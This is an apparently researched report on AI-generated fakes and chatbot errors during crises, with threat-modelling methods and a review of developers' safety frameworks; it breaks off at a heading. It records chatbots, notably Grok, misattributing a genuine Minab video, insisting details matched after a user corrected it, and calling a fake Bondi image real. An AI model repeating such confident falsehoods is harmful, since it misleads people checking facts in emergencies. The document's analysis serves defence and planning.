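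In this case, demand for news led people to make fake pictures of the suspect with AI. They were not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, and many apparently thought they were helping. FOX 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that the fakes fooled some local police. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced.

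After Tyler Robinson was arrested on 12 September, people compared his mugshot with the AI-generated face, noticed that the chin, mouth and nose differed, and concluded that the FBI had the wrong man. The interaction account predicts that fakes become less persuasive once confirmed news arrives, but here it made an earlier fake look like proof of a cover-up. Old photographs could hardly have had this effect, because the sharpened picture was persuasive only as a version of the FBI's own evidence.

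Stockwell warns that such pictures could lead people to accuse or attack someone who resembles the invented face. The fact-checks by PolitiFact and DW describe no such case after the Kirk shooting.

### When someone has already checked the answer

Grok's response to the user-written note in June 2025 suggests that chatbots give better answers once checked material exists. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, saw a similar pattern in the 2026 war with Iran. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on 27 February to 147 on 28 February, the first day of the war, and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned it 560 times in 17 languages.

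Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 160 children and five staff by ASL19's count. Some people claimed the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key clips to Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings.

But this is Factnameh's own account of its influence, and it counts mentions rather than correct replies. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) traces Grok's answers about one genuine video from Minab on 1 March. Grok first attributed the video to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and kept replying that the details matched exactly, even after a user pointed out that they did not. In replies to other users, it attributed the video to a 2021 attack in Kabul. Later that day, it correctly placed the video in Minab.

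Both accounts cover the same chatbot and the same attack, when Factnameh was already publishing. A fact-check therefore helps only when the chatbot's search finds it. Some organizations unintentionally make their fact-checks harder to find by blocking the software that AI companies use to read websites. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked this software and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

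Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested the effect more directly by asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims just before publishing its fact-checks, and again afterwards. In the first five months it listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from afterwards. Of those six, five were old mistakes that persisted and one was new. An entry on the list can cover several chatbots, and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

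Other news could also have improved the second set of answers, but some corrected replies cited Full Fact, which suggests that its articles helped. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer tools rather than the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the same claims on its website and reported that Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors and fact-checks were already online, so the results do not show how the consumer product would have performed before the fact-checks were published.

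### How chatbots scored on news in 2026

Suzgun and colleagues ran the most detailed of the 2026 tests. Each day for 14 days in February, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News stories in six languages, and they put all 2,100 to six chatbots. The best four answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Without web search, chatbots answered only 51% to 61% of the English questions correctly. Scores also fell by about 16 percentage points in a one-day trial without answer options, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

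More than 70% of the errors arose because the search found nothing useful or found a source with different details. These failures clustered around local events and little-known names. The families downwind of the warehouse may therefore get wrong answers, because their questions are very local. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, partly because the chatbots relied on English sources.

The researchers then added a false detail to some of the English questions. The table compares the four chatbots they tested this way. Its first column covers all six languages.

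| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false detail | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

People in a crisis often ask this kind of question without knowing it. Someone who asked "Who attacked the old couple at République?" would have assumed that an attack took place.

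In July 2026, chatbots did better on false premises. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

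Newer models may explain part of the difference from February, but the tests also differed. NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every story in NPR's test, whereas nobody had debunked the false details that Suzgun and colleagues had only just invented. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found more inaccurate answers where dubious sources are common and reliable ones are sparse, as is usual on the web in the first hours of a crisis.

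Scores in other 2026 reports depend heavily on the test. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found material flaws in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections, but it counted political slant and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI scored ChatGPT at 91.1% and Grok at 57.1% on accuracy alone, almost the reverse of their order in the BBC test. Companies have since released newer models, so none of these figures is a reliable error rate for today's chatbots.

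Most of these tests also begin too late to measure what happens during an information vacuum. The BBC asks questions whose answers journalists have already reported. Full Fact comes closer by asking before it publishes, but its staff have usually found the answer by then. A direct test would ask each chatbot the same question every ten minutes from the first report of an event, and judge each reply by what anyone could have known at the time. In the first hour or two, the correct reply would often be that the answer is not yet known.

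## Judging when fakes make people doubt real evidence

Both the demand account and the interaction account assume that reliable news can end an information vacuum. Synthetic media may weaken that assumption, because people who know that anyone can generate a convincing video may doubt a real one. If they do, ambiguity, in the terms of the law of rumor, stays high or even rises after the evidence arrives.

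The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself issuing an unlawful order and claims that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges eventually reject it, presumably because they must spend time examining it.

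### How far to believe one video

Suppose a video shows flames reaching a chemical tank at the burning warehouse. A viewer doesn't know who filmed it but knows what percentage of similar videos are fake. If 1% are fake, the viewer should be 99% confident that this one is real. If 30% are fake, the viewer should be only 70% confident in the same video.

Now suppose a reliable verifier approves 95% of real videos and mistakenly approves 5% of fakes. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an approved video is real:

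chance real = (share real × 0.95) / (share real × 0.95 + share fake × 0.05)

When 30% of 1,000 videos are fake, the verifier approves 665 of the 700 real ones and 15 of the 300 fakes, so an approved video has a 98% chance of being real (665 out of 680). The table also includes a weak verifier, who approves 60% of real videos and 40% of fakes.

| What the viewer knows | Chance the video is real if 1% are fake | Chance if 30% are fake |
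|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 99% | 70% |
| The reliable verifier approved it | 99.9% | 98% |
| The weak verifier approved it | 99.3% | 78% |
| The reliable verifier rejected it | 84% | 11% |

The reliable verifier restores almost all the lost confidence, and the weak one restores little. The bottom row shows that a rejection is much stronger evidence of a fake in some cases than in others. When only 10 of 1,000 videos are fake, even the reliable verifier rejects more real videos (5% of 990) than fakes (95% of 10).

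Nobody knows what share of crisis videos are fake. It is probably well below the one-fifth that fact-checkers found in both wars with Iran, since fact-checkers mostly examine false items. But a viewer's confidence in a video depends on how common the viewer thinks fakes are. Someone who wrongly thinks that 30% of videos are fake will doubt real ones far more than they should.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the liar's dividend as a calculation, and considers cameras that add a digital signature forgers cannot copy. Suppose 600 of the 700 real videos carry one. Viewers can then trust those 600 completely, but only 100 of the remaining 400 are real, so confidence in an unsigned video falls from 70% to 25%. People would then be less likely to believe a resident who filmed the fire on an old phone that cannot add a signature.

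### Netanyahu's sixth finger

During the 2026 war with Iran, the light in a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu made part of his palm look like a sixth finger. An X post pointing out that AI makes this mistake drew nearly 5 million views, according to Chopra. People speculated that an Iranian strike had killed or wounded Netanyahu and that Israel was hiding it with an AI-generated double.

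Researchers quickly explained the finger, and a few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. Skeptics objected that his cup stayed full after a large sip. They also shared one detector's rating of the video as 96.9% AI-generated, although results from other detectors contradicted it. When he posted a third video, with the American ambassador, people said his ears were the wrong shape.

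Apparent extra fingers and a detector score of 96.9% were poor reasons for doubt. Current generators rarely make that mistake with hands, and the score does not mean a video has a 96.9% chance of being fake. More footage didn't help much, since each new video gave people more details to question.

But they had one better reason to be suspicious. In the first days of the war, Netanyahu's official account had posted a 72-second message to Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the voice was AI-generated, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The clip established that his office was willing to publish synthetic recordings of him, though nobody has shown that it contributed to the rumor.

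### The school in Minab

After the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day of the same war, journalists located the site using satellite images, eyewitness videos and signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. Five days into the war, EBU reported that nobody had claimed responsibility, so it was still unclear who had carried out the strike.

Some people doubted that the children had been there because the strike fell on a Saturday, but Saturday is a school day in Iran. Others wrongly accused RTVE of publishing a fake picture of the destruction, and Grok's answers supported the accusation. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated, and that later checks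 confirmed it was authentic.

Iranian officials had also damaged their own credibility. The embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, which a SynthID check identified as made with Google's AI. Chopra describes what appears to be the same image, and found that few people online minded. One Reddit user quoted there thought "the meaning is real". But anyone who learned that the government had illustrated real deaths with a fake picture had reason to doubt its photograph of the graves.

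A fake that supports a true accusation can also make people doubt real evidence. In January 2026, Iranian security forces killed protesters, and guards searched phones for footage. Some witnesses in Shiraz photographed only the blood on the pavement, because raising the phone higher might have exposed them. In April, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a scene from the crackdown. Fact-checkers showed that it was fake, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the government dismiss the genuine evidence. In their view, a fake only has to create "an interval of doubt", so it can have this effect even if it is later debunked.

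People may keep doubting real evidence even when it is well corroborated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March, an X user posted colored "heatmaps" as proof that news photographs of the victims were AI-generated. Two specialists thought the heatmaps looked wrong, and one believed that AI had made them. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, posted his originals beside the edited versions, predicted that this would convince nobody, and later deleted the post.

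A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. His pictures should have been strong evidence, but both men worked for the same agency, and Kouchari had taken his pictures for a state-affiliated outlet. People who distrusted the Iranian state could therefore reject both sets. anlen and Alimardani conclude that the heatmaps only had to confirm what people already suspected.

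### The Bondi Beach selfie

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer, who took a selfie with blood on his face. The selfie appeared on X about two hours after the shooting. Ynet's *‘Covered in ketchup’* reports that he later told an Australian royal commission that the abuse and the AI manipulations began almost immediately. People called him an actor and said the blood was ketchup or paint.

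By the next day, people were sharing an AI-generated picture of Ostrovsky smiling while a makeup artist painted blood on his face. *It's A Fake Image* (Thompson, 2025) quotes an X post that used the picture to claim that the victims "were actors". The picture received more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025). The people sharing it were using a fake image as proof that a real one was staged, rather than being wary of images in general.

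A SynthID check showed that the picture was AI-generated, but other tools misled people who tried to verify it. ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot all identified it as real when Gizmodo tested them for *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*, and so did several AI detectors. *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack* (Taouk, Workman and Hair, 2025) reports that the Russian disinformation site Pravda ran an article showing the picture next to a detector's verdict of "100 per cent human".

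Grok told users that the fake was "consistent with a real photo". AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* quotes a reply in which Grok also reportedly described an image of Ostrovsky covered in blood as staged or fake. If that image was the genuine selfie, anyone relying on Grok would have misjudged both pictures.

Lala (2026) notes in *From Confusion to Extremism* that officials and fact-checkers quickly debunked the Bondi deepfakes, but argues that the lingering uncertainty could draw people to extremist groups that offer simple answers. Lala has no evidence that this happened after Bondi. AAP's *Patterns of misinformation swirl around Bondi massacre* reports that NewsGuard found almost 1,000 social media mentions of the claim that Israel was involved in the attack, and that a NewsGuard analyst described the claim's traction within Australia as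 "limited but measurable". The harm to Ostrovsky is much clearer, since he saw the pictures while hospital staff were preparing him for surgery.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Early experiments suggested that video was hard to deny. Schiff and colleagues showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, mostly as text and sometimes as video. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The researchers' Brookings summary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, reports that in one study, 44% of people who had read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the denial. For people who had watched a video, the denial made no significant difference. The researchers thought this might change as people became more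 aware of deepfakes.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again. In a German-language study in early 2024, they showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the politician's leadership ability and how manipulated they thought the clip was.

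| Rating | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership, Texas politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership, Connecticut politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Manipulation, Texas politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Manipulation, Connecticut politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim did much better than the apology, but the apology may have lowered both ratings by itself, because it confirms that the clip is real and admits the offense. Grohmann and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because they had no group that read nothing. Schiff and colleagues' earlier video experiments had no apology group, so the gap doesn't show that people have become easier to persuade since then.

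The study's own analysis supports this. The deepfake claim raised the leadership rating by 1.22 points on average, but only 0.20 of that came through the belief that someone had manipulated the clip. A plausible explanation for the other five sixths is that apologizing hurt the rating. The most worrying result may be that even after the Texas politician had apologized, viewers were on average undecided (4.09) about whether the genuine clip was real.

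Neither group of researchers found that a denial reduced people's general trust in the media. But each experiment tested a brief exposure, and months of such denials during a war could have a different effect.

Real-world denials of authentic evidence can also fail. In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in a post that an authentic recording of him was an AI fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the public response with the response to an actual deepfake, and concludes that Ardol's claim deceived fewer people. One person told him that he was not important enough for anyone to fake his voice. But the response to Ardol's post also showed more uncertainty, which may be enough for someone trying to discredit a real recording.

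### Would people have denied the evidence anyway?

Denial is much older than AI. The rumor about Paul McCartney's lookalike spread in 1969. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians gained from denying written reports, which can be faked without AI. Deniers may need only talk, as in a YouTube video where four men called Ostrovsky's bleeding head "very crisis actor-ish" and mentioned makeup. McGuirk (2026) reports in *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'* that a Google executive told an Australian inquiry in July 2026 that the video met YouTube's standards and would stay online.

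On this view, what people doubt depends mainly on their loyalties and whom they trust. The Bondi case strongly supports this, because people who rejected a genuine selfie accepted an AI-generated picture the next day. A general fear of fakes should have made them doubt both.

The Netanyahu case is harder to explain this way. People treated a shadow on his palm as evidence of a fake only because they had learned that AI draws extra fingers. Without video generators, his enemies would also have struggled to dismiss a new video of him drinking coffee. Those who wanted him dead were probably quicker to believe the rumor, but the argument about the finger could persuade people with no stake in the war.

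Minab falls between the two, because Iranian opposition accounts distrusted the state long before it had image generators, and the schoolbag picture gave them a new reason to doubt it.

The warehouse arithmetic suggests that distrust and fakes lower confidence in approved videos much more together than either does alone. A distrustful viewer who thinks the verifier would approve anything learns nothing from its approval. When 1% of videos are fake, this viewer is 99% confident that an approved video is real, and a trusting viewer is 99.9% confident. When 30% are fake, the trusting viewer is still 98% confident, but the distrustful one is only 70% confident. This fits the interaction account, with trusted verification in place of plentiful news.

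Researchers could measure how much AI helps people deny real evidence by showing viewers the same real footage, followed by a claim either that AI made it or that actors staged it. If both claims were equally persuasive, among trusting and distrustful viewers alike, the objection would be largely right. None of these experiments includes that comparison.

Doubting real evidence is most dangerous when the evidence is a warning. Israel's evacuation warnings to Tehran in June 2025 were sometimes vague or came in the middle of the night. Alimardani and Rigot write that many Iranians trusted neither the Israeli nor the Iranian government, and that AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside the official messages. A family that took a real warning for a fake might have stayed in a building that Israel was about to bomb. Nobody has counted how many families did this, and some would have ignored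 the warning anyway because it came from Israel.

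## Writing a threat model for synthetic media in crises

A forged evacuation alert might reach a few hundred families, while the AI video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing drew millions of views. Anyone deciding which kind of fake to worry about more needs a threat model, a written account of how a particular harm could happen. It should be detailed enough for someone else to find the weak step.

### Six questions

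In the earlier warehouse fire example, parents must decide at three whether to fetch their children, but air readings aren't due until six. A picture of dead birds outside the school appears online.

1. Who acts? Name a kind of person with a known way of working, such as the owner of a local Facebook page who earns money from views. "Bad actors" is too vague to plan against, and the person may mean no harm.

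2. What do they want? The page owner wants views and will have moved on by tomorrow. Someone with a grudge against the warehouse company will keep posting after a correction.

3. What does the crisis give them? Here it is an afternoon in which no official can say whether the smoke is poisonous. Government Communications' *RESIST 3*, a guide for British officials, recommends assessing one's own weaknesses like this before trying to counter any threat.

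4. What does AI add? Compare the picture with whatever the page owner would have posted without an image generator. An old photograph of dead birds might have done nearly as well, unless the fake shows the school's own sign.

5. Who is affected, and what might they do? Parents could drive through the smoke to reach the school. Count the people who might act on the picture separately from those who only see it.

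6. What stops it? A teacher could look outside and tell the parents' messaging group that there are no dead birds. List only safeguards that would work before three o'clock.

The answers should also state when somebody has to step in. CETaS reached a similar conclusion for the British government after interviewing 25 experts and simulating an AI-driven security incident. According to Think Digital Partners, CETaS recommended indicators and severity thresholds that officials would use to decide when to escalate. At the warehouse, the fire service might decide to answer any false claim that reaches the parents' group before three and leave the rest until evening.

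### Three stages where AI can enter

The fourth question is easier to answer one stage at a time. Stockwell divides the life of false content into generation, distribution and consumption. During generation, AI can fabricate evidence or inflammatory pictures. During distribution, AI-run news sites turn trending posts into polished articles, and bot networks share them. During consumption, people ask chatbots about the event, and the chatbots may draw on the same viral posts.

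AI may contribute nothing at one stage and a lot at another. In the Southport case, a person could have typed the false name without AI, but an AI-run site made it look like news. A threat model that covers only image generators would leave out the site's role.

The stages can also run in the opposite order, when consumers of news make fakes themselves. Some did this by asking Grok to sharpen the FBI's photograph of Charlie Kirk's suspected killer. A threat model should therefore trace how consumers put falsehoods back into circulation, including by posting screenshots of chatbot replies as evidence.

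### Ranking threats by volume or by timing

Two analysts can agree on all six answers and still disagree about which threat is worse. One may use a volume model, which rates a threat by how much false material AI lets people produce and how real it looks. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) takes this view, arguing that generative AI greatly expands the "scale, speed, perceived quality and precision" of deception, while detection and response remain slow and costly.

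The other analyst may use a timing model, rating a threat by who must make a decision before reliable news arrives. This model fits the interaction account, while the volume model fits the supply account.

Suppose 5 million people see a polished fake video of a prime minister resigning, and the real prime minister appears on television ten minutes later. If one viewer in 100,000 does something harmful in those ten minutes, the video causes 50 harmful acts. Now suppose 2,000 people in a flooded valley receive a crude voice message that sends them toward a bridge already under water, and nobody corrects it for two hours. If one in 20 sets off for the bridge, the message puts 100 people in danger.

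The volume model ranks the video far higher because it has 2,500 times the audience and looks better, while the timing model ranks the voice message higher.

Chatbots make errors where reporting is thin, which supports the timing model's emphasis on missing news. By contrast, the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, was thoroughly reported, and all the leading chatbots NewsGuard tested except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity, according to an article on the national security site Lawfare.

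But the timing model can overlook harm that builds up without a deadline. Months of fake pictures of violent migrants might cause no incident, yet lead people to assume within minutes of the next attack that a migrant was responsible.

### The Demos workshop

In September 2025, the British think tank Demos and CETaS brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to work through four invented crises. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes them:

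- a collapse of confidence in British banks
- a far-right chemical attack that deepfakes and coordinated falsehoods blame on a minority
- a breakdown of the legal system after AI corrupts digital records
- a foreign technology power that uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services

For each crisis, the experts mapped how citizens, malicious actors, governments, platforms and service providers would affect one another, then added possible interventions. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used a similar method in 2020. A summary by the centre shows adversaries in red, defenders in blue, the public in green and points for intervention in yellow.

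The banking scenario has about six steps:

1. A hostile state spends months spreading exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks.
2. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light.
3. People take the thefts as proof of a cover-up and stop believing official reassurances.
4. Panic spreads through messaging apps and deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
5. Banking systems fail under the rush of withdrawals and transfers.
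6. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which seems to confirm the collapse.

Seger points out that every step has a basis in real conditions or events. That makes the sequence possible, but it could still be unlikely. If each step had a 50% chance of following the one before it, the whole chain would have about a 1.6% chance of happening.

Deepfakes appear only at step 4. If that step had a 40% chance of happening without them, the chance of the whole chain would fall from about 1.6% to 1.25%. These percentages are invented, and there are other routes to a banking panic, but the example illustrates why a workshop is better at finding routes to a disaster than at estimating how likely the disaster is or how much AI adds to the risk.

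Seger writes that earlier exercises of this kind anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the Southport riots. A fair assessment of the exercises would also count the scenarios that have not come true. One of CSER's six scenarios was "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction.

### Four scenarios under both models

The table applies both models to four threats, two of which overlap with the Demos scenarios. The entries are judgments. The ranks reflect only how likely AI is to change what people do (1 is the most likely), not how bad the result would be.

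| Scenario | Importance | Ambiguity | Time to authoritative correction | Marginal effect of AI | Rank by volume | Rank by timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False suspect after an attack | High, especially for the group accused | High until police describe the suspect | Hours to days | Usually small | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Fake evacuation order in a disaster | Extreme, for a few people | Moderate, but high if phones or power fail | Minutes to hours | Moderate | 4 | 1 |
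| Fabricated strike in a nuclear standoff | Extreme | High for the public, lower for leaders | Minutes for leaders, hours or days for the public | Very small on leaders, moderate on the public | 1 | 4 |
| False report of a bank failure | High for depositors | High, because outsiders cannot inspect the bank's books | Minutes for a denial, longer for one that people believe | Small, unless the bank is nearly out of cash | 3 | 2 or 3 |

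A rumor that names a false suspect ranks high by volume because it can produce tens of thousands of posts in a day. But AI adds little to starting one, since anyone can make up a name. AI adds more if a chatbot repeats the name to people who are trying to check it. It would also add more in a version of the Demos chemical attack scenario where a forged video shows a member of the minority claiming responsibility, because a typed accusation offers no such apparent evidence.

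A fake evacuation order requires the least content of any threat in the model because one short message to a few thousand people is enough. The sender might be a prankster, a burglar who wants empty houses or a state that wants blocked roads. Anyone can type such a message, but AI can add the cloned voice of a local fire chief and fluent versions in every language spoken in the area.

Official alert systems are the main safeguard, because a forger cannot easily send messages through them. They can still be slow to correct an error. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and took 38 minutes to send those phones a correction. Even after officials expose a fake order, it can do harm by making residents hesitate to follow the next real one.

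A false report that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, because depositors who know the bank is sound may still withdraw their money for fear that others will empty it first. Seger recalls that in 2019, false rumors on WhatsApp led customers of Britain's Metro Bank to withdraw money although the bank was solvent. The rumors involved no deepfake, but they were plausible because the bank's share price had been falling.

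Suppose a bank can pay out 15% of its deposits in a day. A text rumor leads customers to withdraw 5%, and a deepfake of a trusted broadcaster raises this to 9%, so the bank survives either way. If customers are already nervous, the text alone might lead them to withdraw 12%, and the deepfake's extra four points would bring the total to 16%, more than the bank can pay. AI therefore makes almost no difference to the outcome on most days, but on a few it determines whether the bank runs out of cash.

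Deepfakes of financial figures can persuade some people to move money. Seger mentions a person who put £76,000 into a nonexistent fund after scammers faked videos of Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance broadcaster. That victim had no reason to expect an urgent denial from Lewis, whereas a bank's press office would answer calls within minutes. But its denial might not help much, because a failing bank would also issue one.

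### Misleading a few people for a few minutes

Fabricated evidence of a strike ranks first by volume because so many fakes are made during wars. When nuclear-armed India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, people shared synthetic images of dead Pakistanis and militants as proof of India's attack. Stockwell also describes a deepfake in which Pakistan's prime minister seemed to concede defeat, and AI-generated videos of drones entering Pakistani territory. Stockwell gives no example of a fake that changed a military decision.

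A fake can do severe harm even if few people see it. A riot takes hundreds of people and a bank run takes thousands, but a handful of people can order a nuclear strike. If a fake convinces them that missiles are minutes away, they may feel forced to decide before anyone can check it, and removing the fake an hour later would not undo an order to strike.

Leaders have ways to check that the public lacks. They can use satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, radar, a direct line to the other government and a telephone call to the base in the video. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a video of a burning air base is real. If it is real, there is a 1% chance that the base answers the phone and reports nothing unusual. If it is fake, there is a 95% chance. After a normal call, the chance that the strike is real is:

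(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

A dead line has the opposite effect, because it is much more likely after a real strike:

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

That second calculation assumes whoever made the video did not also cut the line. If they did, the line would be dead whether or not the strike was real, so the silence would not be evidence either way and the chance should stay at 20%. A fake combined with a cyberattack on communications is therefore much more dangerous than a better-looking fake.

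Sensors can also fail without any deception. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. That expectation gave him a second way to test the report. Fakes are most dangerous when officials have lost any second way to test what they see.

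Some officials may also get their news from the same sources as the public. In December 2016, a website published a false, text-only article about an Israeli threat to destroy Pakistan. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. His reply was a public boast rather than a military order, but it could have frightened another government.

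The threat model should include two other routes. First, early-warning satellites may not detect a small drone strike, so leaders would depend on slower reports. Second, leaders who know that a strike never happened could still face a public that has seen the video and demands revenge. AI probably adds most to the threat through the second route, because most of the public cannot check with the air base whether the strike happened.

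The risk from this scenario is hard to express as one number. Guessing a one-in-a-million chance gives an expected harm 100 times lower than guessing one in 10,000, and no evidence favors either guess. It is more useful to record the low likelihood and the extreme severity separately, then ask which check would have to fail for the scenario to occur.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

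Large AI developers publish threat models for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation", one of four categories of systemic risk. These risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A fake evacuation order or a bank run could cause harm on that scale, though the Southport riots fell far short of it.

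OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring how people use a released model may suit this risk better than testing the model beforehand.

OpenAI had made a related choice in April 2025, when it moved persuasion out of its separate Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns the risk to the company's rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

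Monitoring how people use a model is reasonable because a picture of a burning school can be harmless in a film but dangerous during a real fire, and developers can't predict which use will occur by testing the model before release. But a developer sees only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), threat actors typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and seldom stay on one platform. Closing an account a week later also doesn't help people who acted on a fake within the hour.

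Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

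The change must come about "over the course of interactions with the model". This describes a person talking to a chatbot, not someone who sees a fake picture on X. Google DeepMind's tests also focus on such interactions. In a study described in March 2026, the company measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI or a comparison without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behavior again (Google DeepMind, 2026). This design can estimate a chatbot's persuasive effect well, but it would not detect the effect of a forged evacuation order.

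Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to have workable defenses. Both assumptions are weakest in an information vacuum, where harm can occur within minutes, before the usual defenders have anything to report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for persuasion. Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Its Claude models produce text and speech, so in a crisis they are more likely to produce a wrong answer, a forged article or an announcement in a cloned-sounding voice than a fake photograph.

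Regulation probably explains much of this coverage. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the European Union's code of practice, also lists manipulation among four main risks, and OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to comply with that code. Developers' limits mostly concern other dangers, so someone planning for a crisis should not assume that a model within those limits is safe for this purpose.

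### Mistakes that distort the estimate

A threat model can answer all six questions and still mislead if it treats the number of fakes as a measure of harm. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* sets out building blocks for a method that could estimate the harm from state information campaigns, which suggests that researchers are still far from having one. Until they do, it is better to write "no measured effect" than to give a count of fakes.

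View counts are a poor measure of how many people believed a fake. Stockwell reports that the fake picture of Arsen Ostrovsky with a makeup artist had more than 10 million views, but a planner needs to know what viewers did next, such as whether they threatened survivors.

Analysts may also assume a hostile state is responsible when the motive is money. The Demos banking scenario begins with a hostile state, but a fraudster who has bet on a bank's shares falling could spread the same rumor. CETaS lists financial scams among the main misuses of AI in the 2025 elections. The distinction affects the response, because cutting off advertising income may stop a page owner who posts for money but will not deter an intelligence agency.

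Evidence from elections can also be misleading when applied to crises. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns* reports that CETaS found no evidence that AI had a measurable effect on the result of the 2024 US presidential election. This offers some reassurance about elections, but voters have months to hear a fake corrected before they act, while a family in a flooded valley may have twenty minutes.

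## Choosing measures for AI developers

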